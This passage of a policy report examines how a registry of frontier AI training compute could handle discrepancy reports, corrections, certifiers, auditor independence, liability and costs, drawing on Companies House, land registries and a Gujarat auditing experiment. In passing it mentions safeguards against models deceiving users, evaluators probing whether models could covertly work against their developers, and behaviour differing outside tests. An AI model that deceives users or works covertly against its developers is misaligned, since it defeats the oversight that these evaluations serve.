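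The second half of that test would work badly for compute, because a cloud provider can see that X's figure is too low but has little idea whether X is hiding something. A numerical rule would be easier to follow. For example, it could require the provider to report any gap larger than the registry's margin of error, and any smaller gap that would move a run across a threshold.

From July 2027, EU rules will generally require regulated businesses to report a discrepancy within 14 days, but will let them first ask the customer about a typing error or, if they have no suspicions, about outdated information. This would resolve many innocent cases without involving the registrar. It would be risky in X's case, because a developer that had lied would have time to prepare an explanation before any official asked for its logs.

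It is hard to tell how many errors the duty has exposed. HM Treasury, in *The Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2022* (2022), expected the 2023 change to create more work for businesses and Companies House but did not quantify it. Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom’s People with Significant Control register*, list discrepancy reports among the standard ways to verify ownership, alongside sworn declarations and checks by professionals. But Companies House's recent totals for corrections and removals don't separate cases that began with a bank's report from those its own staff found. An AI registry should publish the number of reports from each type of source and their outcomes, so that legislators can judge whether the duty is worth its cost.

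### Which reports deserve an investigation?

The registrar should first check whether the two figures really conflict. If the registry allows a 30% margin, X's declaration of 9.0 × 10^25 covers anything from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. Suppose the provider is confident that utilisation was between 35% and 45%. Its records then imply a total between 1.05 and 1.35 × 10^26. The two ranges overlap, so both companies could be acting honestly, but the overlap, from 1.05 to 1.17 × 10^26, is entirely above the threshold. The registrar therefore has good reason to question X, but not yet to accuse it of anything.

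How strictly the registrar should filter reports depends on its workload. Companies House, whose register now holds 5.48 million companies, added over 300 staff to use its new powers. The EU's AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A registry with a few dozen frontier models could examine every credible report and would need triage mainly to decide which to investigate first. A discrepancy that affects safety duties should come before one that changes only the second digit of a very large number.

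### What happened when Companies House began to ask questions

For most of its history, Companies House filed what it received. The government's factsheet *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* explains that the registrar had to accept information if it was "properly delivered", and had limited powers to query or correct it.

That changed in March 2024. Companies House's *Then and now* (2025) explains that officials can now query or reject a filing that seems incomplete, inaccurate or misleading. They can also remove false information faster, and don't always need an outside complaint first. Under section 1092A of the Companies Act, the registrar can compel a company to answer a formal query. Depending on the answer, or if none arrives, officials may correct or annotate the entry, prosecute, or strike the company off the register.

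The registrar's statutory objectives include making sure that the register is accurate and contains everything it should, but they don't mean that someone has checked each entry.

The table shows what Companies House did in the year to March 2026, using figures from its *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) and *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

| Action | Number |
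|---|---|
| Suspicious filings stopped before they reached the register | 26,797 (10,588 the year before) |
| Companies that officials took action against | 157,679 |
| Registered office addresses removed | 151,000 |
| Documents removed as inaccurate or misleading | 22,900 |
| Companies with an annotation on their record, in total by March 2026 | 1,060 |
| Companies sent towards fast-track removal for registering on a false basis | 920 |
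| Cases referred to the Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct | 231 |

These figures show that a registrar with power to query entries will find much to correct, but they don't measure how much more accurate the register has become. Companies House told a parliamentary committee that the share of companies with incorrect information was probably at the upper end of 15–20%. On today's register, 20% would be about 1.1 million companies, roughly seven times the number officials acted against in 2025-26. The 15–20% estimate is rough, and Companies House was working on a better one. The National Audit Office is examining whether the reforms have made the register more reliable (*Reforms to Companies House*), but had not reported by the end of August 2026.

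Errors were much easier to find when a field was blank. *Companies*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Paul Scully (2021), reported that 11,107 companies, or 0.25% of the register, had broken the rules by listing no owner. Software can find an empty field in seconds, but a plausible false name looks like a true one. An AI registrar who checked only that every field was filled in would likewise miss a false compute figure.

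Most of the removals in the table concerned addresses. If a company uses an improper address, Companies House can substitute Companies House's own address and strike the company off if it doesn't supply a proper one. A compute figure has no harmless substitute. If the registrar deleted X's figure, readers would know less, so the registrar should usually annotate or correct such an entry rather than remove it.

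### What identity checks can and can't fix

Since 18 November 2025, new directors and people with significant control have had to prove their identity, and existing ones have had to do so during the following year. By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements and 11.4% were facing reminders or enforcement, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). The checks had led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data.

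Companies also corrected their own records as the deadline approached. In the week before the checks became compulsory, Companies House accepted 18,500 changes of director, 68% more than at the same time in 2024, and changes to people with significant control rose by 62%. Some of these changes may have come from dishonest people removing their names, but the increase suggests a scheduled check makes companies look at entries they had neglected. The twice-yearly confirmation that McKernon and colleagues propose for AI developers might have a similar effect if officials examined some of the answers.

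An identity check certifies that a person is real, not that what the person files is true. In March 2026 Companies House discovered that criminals had paid real people in a Northern Irish community for their personal details and used them to set up fraudulent companies. Some filers have not yet had to prove even that they are real. Mondaq's *Company Law* reports that the government has delayed identity checks for people who file on a company's behalf until November 2027 at the earliest. For an AI registry, knowing which officer signed X's declaration would mainly help investigators decide whom to question.

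### Should readers see that a query is open?

While X prepares its answer, the registrar could put a public mark on the entry or keep the query confidential. A public mark would warn an insurer about to price a policy on the figure. But if the provider turned out to have overestimated utilisation, the mark would have damaged X's reputation for nothing, and a rival could damage it again by sending another report. The wording of the mark can reduce this harm. "The registrar has asked X to explain this figure" is true whatever the cause, whereas "disputed" suggests somebody has already made a case against X.

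The EU directive allows the registrar to mark a company's entry, if appropriate, while resolving a reported discrepancy. Companies House has been more cautious and had marked only 1,060 companies by March 2026. Its reasons for annotating an entry include a company's failure to answer a formal query. It also plans to add notes when people miss the deadline for identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year*. A missed deadline is a safer reason for a public mark than an accusation, because the registrar can confirm it from its own files.

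The right choice also depends on what the registrar has already told readers. If it has only recorded X's declaration, it can reasonably wait two weeks for an answer before marking the entry. If it has certified the figure, readers are relying on the registrar's own statement, so it should suspend the certificate as soon as it has serious doubts. In both cases it could tell the safety regulator immediately and in confidence, since the regulator may need to act before anyone knows the exact total.

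### How long should X have, and what if it doesn't answer?

X's engineers could probably find the chip records within days, but may need several weeks to separate training from data generation across several clusters. The registrar could require X to preserve and hand over its existing logs within three days, which would leave less time to alter them. It could then allow X 30 days in total to explain the logs, which would make a careful answer more likely. If X had filed hashes of the logs during training, the registrar could also check that nobody had changed them since.

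When a company misses its deadline for identity checks, Companies House sends a default letter. If officials accept the company's explanation, they usually pause enforcement for up to two months. X might also have a good reason for delay, such as a cloud provider being slow to release its records.

If X doesn't answer, the registrar needs a default rule. Leaving the declared figure in place would reward X for saying nothing. Treating M as above the threshold until X proves otherwise would put the burden on the company that has the records. The second rule is better once the provider's records have passed the initial check. Without that check, anyone could impose safety duties on a small developer by making an allegation it couldn't afford to answer.

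English land law similarly stops an objection from blocking a correction forever. Someone who has occupied land for long enough may apply to become its registered owner, and the existing owner can object. If the owner fails to recover the land within the next two years, he can't block a second application. An AI registrar could likewise keep the old figure in place for a limited time after X objects, and X would have to produce evidence within that time.

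Companies House applies another kind of pressure by refusing a company's annual confirmation statement until all its directors have verified their identity. An AI registrar should be careful about copying this. If it refused X's next declaration because X had not answered a question about M, it would lose information about the next training run, which might be the more dangerous one.

### Why the registrar should give reasons

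At the end of the investigation, the registrar might accept X's figure, replace it, or publish a range. It might also be able to show that X's figure is wrong without knowing the right one, as nuclear inspectors could with North Korea's declaration. In that case it should certify only what it knows, for example that "the total exceeded 10^26 FLOP". If the registrar were the European Commission, it might avoid the argument about numbers by designating the model on other grounds.

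Published reasons would matter most in a dispute over definitions. If the registrar decides that private synthetic data counts, every other developer needs to know before filing its own figure. If X objects that the reasons would reveal how it trains its models, the registrar could publish the rule it applied and the type of work it counted, and give the full calculation only to X.

Two recent disputes show what happens when nobody has to issue a public decision. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cyber capability. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as then requiring safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its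 users, and said OpenAI had not put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its tests had not found that ability in this model. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The state's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it is unclear whether one followed. The dispute was over what the framework required, since both sides agreed that the safeguards were absent. A registrar who had to give reasons could at least have told other developers how to read such a promise.

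In the other dispute, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of breaking a safety pledge it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit. They said Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but had not published details of its safety testing until weeks later. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside bodies, including the UK government's AI institute, had tested its models. The pledge was voluntary and nobody had the job of ruling on whether Google had kept it, so each side stood by its own account. Neither dispute concerned training compute.

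### Correcting the record without harming people who relied on it

Land registrars have long had to decide whether to correct an entry after somebody has relied on it. Pamela O'Connor explains their rules in the *IPRA CINDER International Review* (2017). She discusses errors by the registry itself, but not those that result from fraud or are the filer's responsibility.

In her example, Albert owns a plot with a registered encumbrance, which is another person's right over the land, such as a mortgage. He divides the plot in two, and the registry fails to copy the encumbrance to the new titles. As long as Albert owns both plots, the registrar should restore the encumbrance. Albert would lose only a windfall, so nobody has to compensate him. But if he sells one plot to Bertha, who relied on the register, either Bertha or the holder of the encumbrance must lose. Most systems protect Bertha by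 leaving that plot's entry uncorrected, and compensate the holder.

An AI registrar can apply part of this rule. X is in Albert's position because it knew or could have found out the true total. The registrar can therefore correct the entry against X at any time, and X should receive no compensation for duties it ought to have had from the start. An insurer that relied on the entry is in Bertha's position and has a better claim to protection. But the registrar should still correct the entry, because the law can't make a false compute figure true and later readers need the right one.

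The registrar should therefore add the new figure and keep the old one, with the date each appeared. The insurer can then prove what it saw, and a prosecutor can compare X's statements. But keeping every version public can do harm. In one British case, five companies with no genuine business filed false accounts, some claiming turnover of up to £642 million, and named reputable accountants and solicitors as auditors without their knowledge. Companies House later removed several of the accounts, which would otherwise have continued to harm the people they named. In such a case, an AI registrar could hide the old version from the public, keep a copy for courts and investigators, and leave a public note explaining the removal.

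Outdated entries need a different remedy, because often nobody has done anything wrong or has a reason to report the change. O'Connor cites a study of 60 registered land titles in St Lucia, 28% of which were still in the name of someone who had died. Relatives had inherited the land and were using it without telling the registry. They tended to overestimate the cost of registering and underestimate its benefits.

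She points out that the details of a legal rule can make people more or less likely to update the register. In some places, a long-term occupier automatically gets the best title to land when the owner's time to sue runs out. The occupier then has little reason to tell the registrar, and the register still lists someone else. Elsewhere, the occupier gets the title only when the registrar amends the register, so he has a reason to apply. An AI law could likewise give X a benefit only once it updates its entry. For example, the law might let X offer a retrained version of M to customers only after X had filed the new compute total.

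Correcting an entry does little for people who have already read it and don't look again. Companies House can't notify every reader, since people accessed its register 14.6 billion times in 2025-26. A frontier AI registry would have few entries and could let people subscribe to the entries they rely on, much as HM Land Registry alerts owners to activity on their property. The list of subscribers would reveal who was buying or insuring which models, so the registrar should keep it confidential. The registrar should also publish each correction for everyone else.

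### Penalties and appeals

The penalty should depend on why the entry was wrong and what the developer did when it found out. If the developer reports its own mistake before anyone asks, the registrar should usually impose no fine, because a fine would discourage other developers from coming forward. If it corrects the figure only after the registrar asks, a small penalty is reasonable, because otherwise developers would have no reason to look for errors until caught. Penalties for false statements have to be much larger. They should reflect what the developer saved by avoiding the safety duties, which a fixed daily fine can't do.

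The British penalties would not worry a frontier developer. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* reports that the first three people convicted in connection with the identity rules, in September 2026, were fined between £80 and £307, plus costs and a surcharge. One had verified his own identity but had failed to stop an unverified colleague from acting as a director. An AI law could similarly hold a senior officer responsible for failing to stop a false declaration. A personal penalty might affect behaviour more than a fine the company would barely notice, but it might also make the officer reluctant to admit an error.

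Registrars also penalise people by mistake. Britain requires foreign entities that own land there to register their beneficial owners. By March 2026 Companies House had issued 445 penalty notices, worth £23 million, for failing to register, and had reversed, waived or written off 144 of them, almost a third. Some of those 144 entities had registered late or dissolved after a correct penalty, but others had never been subject to the rule. X should therefore be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision.

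The law must also settle what happens during the appeal. X will want everything suspended because, if it wins, it can't easily recover the cost of safety work it never had to do. But if the law suspends the safety duties, X could appeal just to gain time while people use the model. A reasonable compromise is to suspend the fine, keep the duties in force and note the appeal on the entry. A tribunal would need to decide quickly, because a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

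### The same discrepancy in three registries

Suppose the investigation finds that X made an honest mistake and left out the last 25 days. An insurer had priced a policy on the entry and would have charged £400,000 more if it had known the figure was 1.2 × 10^26.

If the registry only records, its entry remains true because it shows only that X declared 9.0 × 10^25 on a certain date. X files an amended declaration and the registrar displays both. If X refused, the registrar could refer the case to a regulator and note that other records implied a higher total, but it would have no checked figure of its own to substitute. As with any recorded entry, the insurer can seek its £400,000 only from X.

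If the registrar had certified the figure, its own statement would be wrong. The registrar would have to withdraw the certificate, explain which check had failed, and issue a corrected certificate for the higher total. It should also review other entries that had passed the same check. A careful certifier would probably have found this error before issuing the certificate, because the cloud provider's records were available from the start. The insurer could then show that an official certificate had misled it, but would still have to prove that somebody was at fault.

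If X had instead declared the right total on day 75 and then kept training, a certificate that read "9.0 × 10^25 FLOP up to day 75" would still be true, and the registrar would only have to issue a later one. A certificate without a date would have become misleading, even though the original calculation was correct.

If the registry guaranteed the figure, the insurer could claim the £400,000 without proving fault, and the registrar could try to recover it from X. The guarantee should cover people who relied on the entry before the registrar publicly marked it as queried, but not those who saw the mark and relied on the figure anyway. If the registrar kept the query confidential, each new reader would add to the fund's possible losses. The registry would also save money by deciding that X's original figure was right, so it would particularly need an independent appeal, open to both the insurer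 and X.

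## Who could certify an entry, and who answers for a mistake?

To certify company X's training compute, an organisation needs access to the chip records, the skill to understand them, and the freedom to contradict X. Five kinds of organisation could do this, but each is weak on at least one of the three.

| Certifier | Access | Skill | Independence | Capacity | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
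| Registrar's own staff | Whatever the law grants, including entry to data centres | Would have to hire engineers | Strong, unless politicians interfere | Small, but so is the number of frontier runs | Often immune |
| Accredited private auditors | Set by law or by their contract with X | Strong on records, weaker on AI training | X usually chooses and pays them | Could grow quickly | To X under the contract; to relying parties only in some cases |
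| Cloud providers | Already hold billing and chip-use records | Know the hardware well | Weak, because X is a customer | Only for runs they host | To X, mainly for breaching confidentiality |
| National AI security institutes | Mostly by agreement with X | Strong on testing models | Take no fees from X but need its cooperation | Limited, with other duties | Often immune |
| Evaluators inside X | Potentially the deepest | Strong on how models behave | Depends on who pays and who approves the report | A few small groups | To X, mainly for revealing too much |

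Cloud providers would be better suited to supplying evidence than to certifying entries. They know how X used their chips, but X may be one of their largest customers, and they may own part of it, as Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic. A provider could sign a statement about its own records and leave someone else to decide whether those records support X's figure.

National institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can test frontier models and don't depend on developers for money. But if a developer could lose its certificate because of an institute's findings, it might share less with the institute, which would then learn less about dangerous capabilities. A government that wants its institute to certify entries should first give it a legal right to developers' records.

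The law can give the registrar's own staff that right from the start. The main difficulty is hiring them, because an engineer who can spot a doctored training log can earn far more at a developer. A small team might be enough for a few dozen entries, and an outside body such as New York's Binghamton centre could lend it experts. Private firms can hire more freely, but they have a reason to please the client that chooses them.

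### What auditors will examine under the arrangements of 2026

Legislators and companies created several kinds of outside review in 2026. As far as their published terms show, none requires the reviewer to confirm how much compute a training run used or who holds a model.

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's to hire an outside auditor every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer must show the auditor everything the auditor reasonably needs, but may forbid it to take notes or copy documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving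 the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The lead auditor signs the report, "certifying the results of the audit", but the audit covers only section 10 of the Act, which deals with the developer's safety framework, transparency reports and statements about catastrophic risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations more broadly, while *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, limits it to the framework requirements. The Act's text supports a narrower reading than Skadden's. Section 18 has a separate requirement, almost identical to New York's, that large developers file a statement of their identity and ownership from January 2027, but the auditor has no duty to check it.

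An Illinois auditor may still have to examine compute. To check that X published a transparency report for every new frontier model, the auditor must find out which of X's models used more than 10^26 operations. Certifying that each of those models was above the threshold would then take little extra work, but the Act doesn't require it.

California enacted two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. An applicant submits its name, the standards it applies, any accreditations and a description of up to 500 words. The register will record auditors rather than certify them, since officials don't have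 to test an applicant's competence before registering it and the register must carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditors listed.

AB 1405 is stricter about how auditors work. Auditors can't audit systems they helped design, and individual auditors can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence, and auditors must keep the supporting documents for ten years. These rules would suit a certifier of training compute. However, a compute certificate alone might fall outside the law, because the certifier would check a number rather than a company's internal controls.

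The second law, SB 813, requires the same state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. The scheme is voluntary, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), passing an audit gives a developer no immunity. If someone sues the developer over harm from its AI, an audit to an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

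The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). As NPR describes it, the accord would not require that auditor to check a registry entry.

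Assessing safety is harder than certifying compute. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside test settings. A compute figure describes what has already happened, so certifying it requires no prediction.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly followed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's. Its first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators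 had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms at length:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
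- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings.

METR's assignment comes closest to checking a registry entry, because OpenAI will let it sample the run's checkpoints and training records. With the chip logs as well, METR could probably estimate the run's compute, but OpenAI has asked it to examine only the model's behaviour. thezvi argues that these agreements fall well short of employee-level access, because the evaluators can't read internal messages and can talk only to certain staff. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

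The developers also want some control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts only confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

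A compute certificate should cause fewer of these arguments, because it needs only a figure or range, a date and a standard. But the certifier must be free to announce that it has refused one, because X could hide the refusal if the contract let it approve the text.

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more hesitant to correct a false figure.

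### How sure does the certifier have to be?

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. They give reasonable assurance when they have gathered enough evidence to make the risk of a serious error low, as they do for a company's annual accounts. For limited assurance they do less, mostly asking questions and checking whether the numbers look plausible. Neither level corresponds to a fixed probability of error.

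The wording shows the level of assurance. For model Y, a limited assurance conclusion might read, "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that X's figure of 2 × 10^26 FLOP is materially wrong under the Commission's guidelines." A reasonable assurance conclusion might read, "In our opinion, X's figure of 2 × 10^26 FLOP is correct in all material respects under the Commission's guidelines." A hurried reader could easily mistake the first for the second.

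For limited assurance, an auditor might interview X's engineers, recalculate the total from the model's size and training data, and compare it with the number of chips. These checks might miss false files if an engineer had made them consistent. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also want evidence from outside X, such as a cloud provider's records of chip use, and might re-run some of the training. If X owned its data centre and kept poor logs, the auditor might be able to offer only limited assurance, or none.

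An error is material if it could change what a reader decides. An error of 5% probably wouldn't matter for Y, but it could put a run declared at 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP above the threshold in Illinois and New York. The auditor therefore has to check runs close to the threshold most carefully.

Accountants can also carry out agreed procedures and report the results without giving an opinion. A registrar would be doing the same if it reported that it re-ran 60 segments and all of them passed. That report is honest and useful to an expert, but a customer would still have to work out whether 60 segments were enough.

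Under AB 1405, licensed accountants can use their profession's attestation standards, which include these forms of report. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards but doesn't specify a level of assurance. A registry should display the level of assurance beside each certified entry, since two certificates could otherwise look the same even if the auditors did very different amounts of work.

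### What happened when auditors in Gujarat stopped working for their clients

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required many factories to have their pollution audited each year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors who reported high readings risked losing the client.

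The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a sample of 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. Under these rules, auditors were assigned to factories at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

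Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while back-checks put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The same auditors reported more honestly at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors.

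Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. A factory that could no longer buy a good report had more reason to clean up. Because the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

### What carries over to frontier AI

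A developer just above 10^26 FLOP has the same motive to report a lower figure as a factory just above the pollution limit, and Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its own auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that reports bad news may still lose next year's contract. The Gujarat auditors gave false readings without being paid a bonus for them.

Paying auditors from a central pool would be easy to copy. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of running its Act, and it could collect auditors' fees the same way. The registrar would then pay the auditor, so X could not withhold the fee.

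Random assignment would help less, because there are so few qualified evaluators. Suppose four firms could certify X's run, but one has a consulting contract with X and another works for a rival. X would know that one of the other two firms would get the job, and could offer both other work. According to Reuters, measures under discussion include barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would narrow the choice further. A registrar could add its own staff to the pool, and should forbid certifiers from doing other business with developers they might assess.

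Back-checks would also have to work differently. An engineer in Gujarat could return to a chimney within days and measure it again, but the registrar would have to re-examine logs and checkpoints that X had preserved. The registrar also couldn't learn much from a certifier's error rate, since a firm might sign only two or three certificates a year. It would learn more by reading the certifier's working papers to see whether the firm had done the checks it claimed.

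The fall in pollution doesn't carry over directly either, because honest certificates would not necessarily make X use less compute. Their benefit would be to bring more runs under the safety duties that already apply to them, and the gain in safety would depend on those duties.

### Who pays when a certificate is wrong?

Suppose a certifier had approved X's wrong figure for model M, and the insurer had undercharged by £400,000 as a result. Under the Illinois Act, X could face a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to hire an auditor or publishing a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The Act sets no fine for an auditor that signs a wrong report, and creates no right for customers or insurers to sue. In California, the state could remove the auditor from its register.

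Penalising X alone makes some sense, because X knows the true figure and usually has the money to pay. But a fine doesn't compensate the insurer, and penalising only X leaves the certifier with little to lose. It also doesn't help if X is bankrupt. The French company PIP secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone, then collapsed in 2010. Many of the women affected sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified PIP's quality system. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim in 2017, but French appeal courts found TÜV negligent in 2021.

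TÜV's defenders argued that it had certified the company's procedures and had no general duty to test the implants. An insurer that relied on an Illinois audit would face a similar argument, because the auditor examined X's compliance with its safety framework and did not certify its compute figure. An auditor that certified the figure could not use that defence.

People who rely on a certificate would face another obstacle in suing for negligence, because courts worry about exposing auditors to claims from anyone who reads their reports. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who had used its accounts to decide whether to buy shares. An AI law could settle this by listing who may rely on a certificate, such as insurers and customers that have told the registrar they are using it.

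If the registrar's own staff made the mistake, the insurer might have no claim. The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), after a fire on a Boeing 707 killed most of the people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft under a system of spot checks. The court held that the agency could decide how much to check, so the government was immune from claims that it had checked too little. A registrar that re-ran 60 segments out of 2,000 could make a similar argument. Immunity makes officials more willing to certify, but readers of the registry should know that they bear the loss if an entry is wrong.

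A compensation fund like a land register's would pay the insurer, but one widely used false entry could exhaust it. Compulsory insurance for certifiers would at least put a solvent company behind each certificate. This insurance would matter most for evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which are too small to pay large claims themselves. Certifiers' insurers would have little data on how often compute certificates are wrong, so they would probably charge a lot at first and limit what they covered.

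### Does a certifier that pays for mistakes check better?

Supporters of liability argue that a certifier will check properly if it has to pay for its errors. Critics reply that it will charge more or refuse difficult cases. Both can be right. Suppose a basic check leaves 5% of certificates wrong, and £1 million of further work per certificate would cut that to 1%. Each wrong certificate costs those who rely on it £100 million in total. The extra work would prevent an average loss of £4 million per certificate, so it is worth doing.

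| Certifier's liability for each wrong certificate | What the extra £1 million of work saves the certifier, on average | Does the work pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | No |
| Up to £10 million | £400,000 | No |
| All £100 million | £4 million | Yes |

With full liability, the certifier would do the extra work and still expect to pay out £1 million per certificate, so its fee would have to rise by about £2 million to cover both. That is a fair price in this example because relying parties would otherwise expect to lose £5 million.

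The certifier would also turn some developers away. If a run were so close to the threshold that even a thorough check had a 20% chance of putting it on the wrong side, the expected payout would be £20 million. The certifier could avoid this risk by certifying only a range. Refusals would harm developers with truthful figures but poor records, especially if the law banned uncertified models. The registrar should therefore be able to enter a model as "declared, not certified".

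Liability works only if somebody discovers the errors. If only one wrong certificate in ten were discovered, the extra work would save a fully liable certifier just £400,000 on average, so the certifier would skip it. A firm with £2 million in the bank also wouldn't fear owing £100 million much more than owing £2 million.

Penalising careless work directly would be cheaper. If the registrar reviewed one certificate in five and could always tell when the certifier had skipped the extra checks, a penalty of slightly more than £5 million would make skipping them unprofitable, even if X's figure was right. The certifier would need to keep its working papers, as AB 1405 already requires of auditors. It should also owe compensation when its carelessness causes a loss, up to an amount it can insure. A certifier that did every required check and was still deceived should owe nothing, and the penalty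 should fall on the developer that lied.

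## Which facts are worth certifying, and what does it cost?

Even when a certifier is honest and competent, a check may cost more than it saves. Whether it does depends partly on which field of the entry is being checked, because a clerk can confirm a company's name in an afternoon but engineers might need months to confirm how much compute a training run used. It also depends on how often developers file false entries and how much harm those entries do, and nobody has measured either for frontier AI.

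### Money and staff

Certificates of training compute have no market price yet, so the best guide is what companies pay for financial audits. American listed companies paid an average of $3.36 million in the 2025 financial year, according to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026). In the previous edition, which *Audit Fees* (2025) summarises, finance companies paid the most, at $4.1 million on average. A compute certificate covers much less than a company's accounts, but few people have the skills to issue one, so it could cost more or less than an audit.

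The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, is a closer comparison. Managers of every listed American company must assess its internal financial controls each year, and larger companies must also pay an auditor to confirm the assessment. A company that outgrows its exemption from the audit therefore moves from something like a recorded entry to something like a certified one. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined a sample of 98 companies and found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost the exemption. The sample doesn't represent all companies, and the rise was probably small because the auditors were already examining the accounts, whereas a compute certifier would usually have no earlier work to build on.

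Checks can also become longer and more expensive over the years. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing its controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the audit regulator, whose officials replied that the standard hadn't changed since 2007.

Public supervision costs a similar amount. The European Commission supervises the largest online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act and charges them for most of this work. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the cost of supervision in 2025 at €42.56 million, with about 138 full-time staff. The Commission supervised 24 services at the end of that year, so each required nearly six staff and about €1.8 million on average.

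The EU caps each platform's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide profit, according to Euronews (2025). An AI registry could charge developers the same way, but under that cap a loss-making developer would pay nothing. The registry should also expect lawsuits, since companies had eleven cases over the EU fees before EU courts when the Commission reported.

Finding staff may be harder than paying for them. Most of the safety staff at the EU's AI Office have technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, but certifying compute would add to their existing work. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) considers the office badly under-resourced and cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

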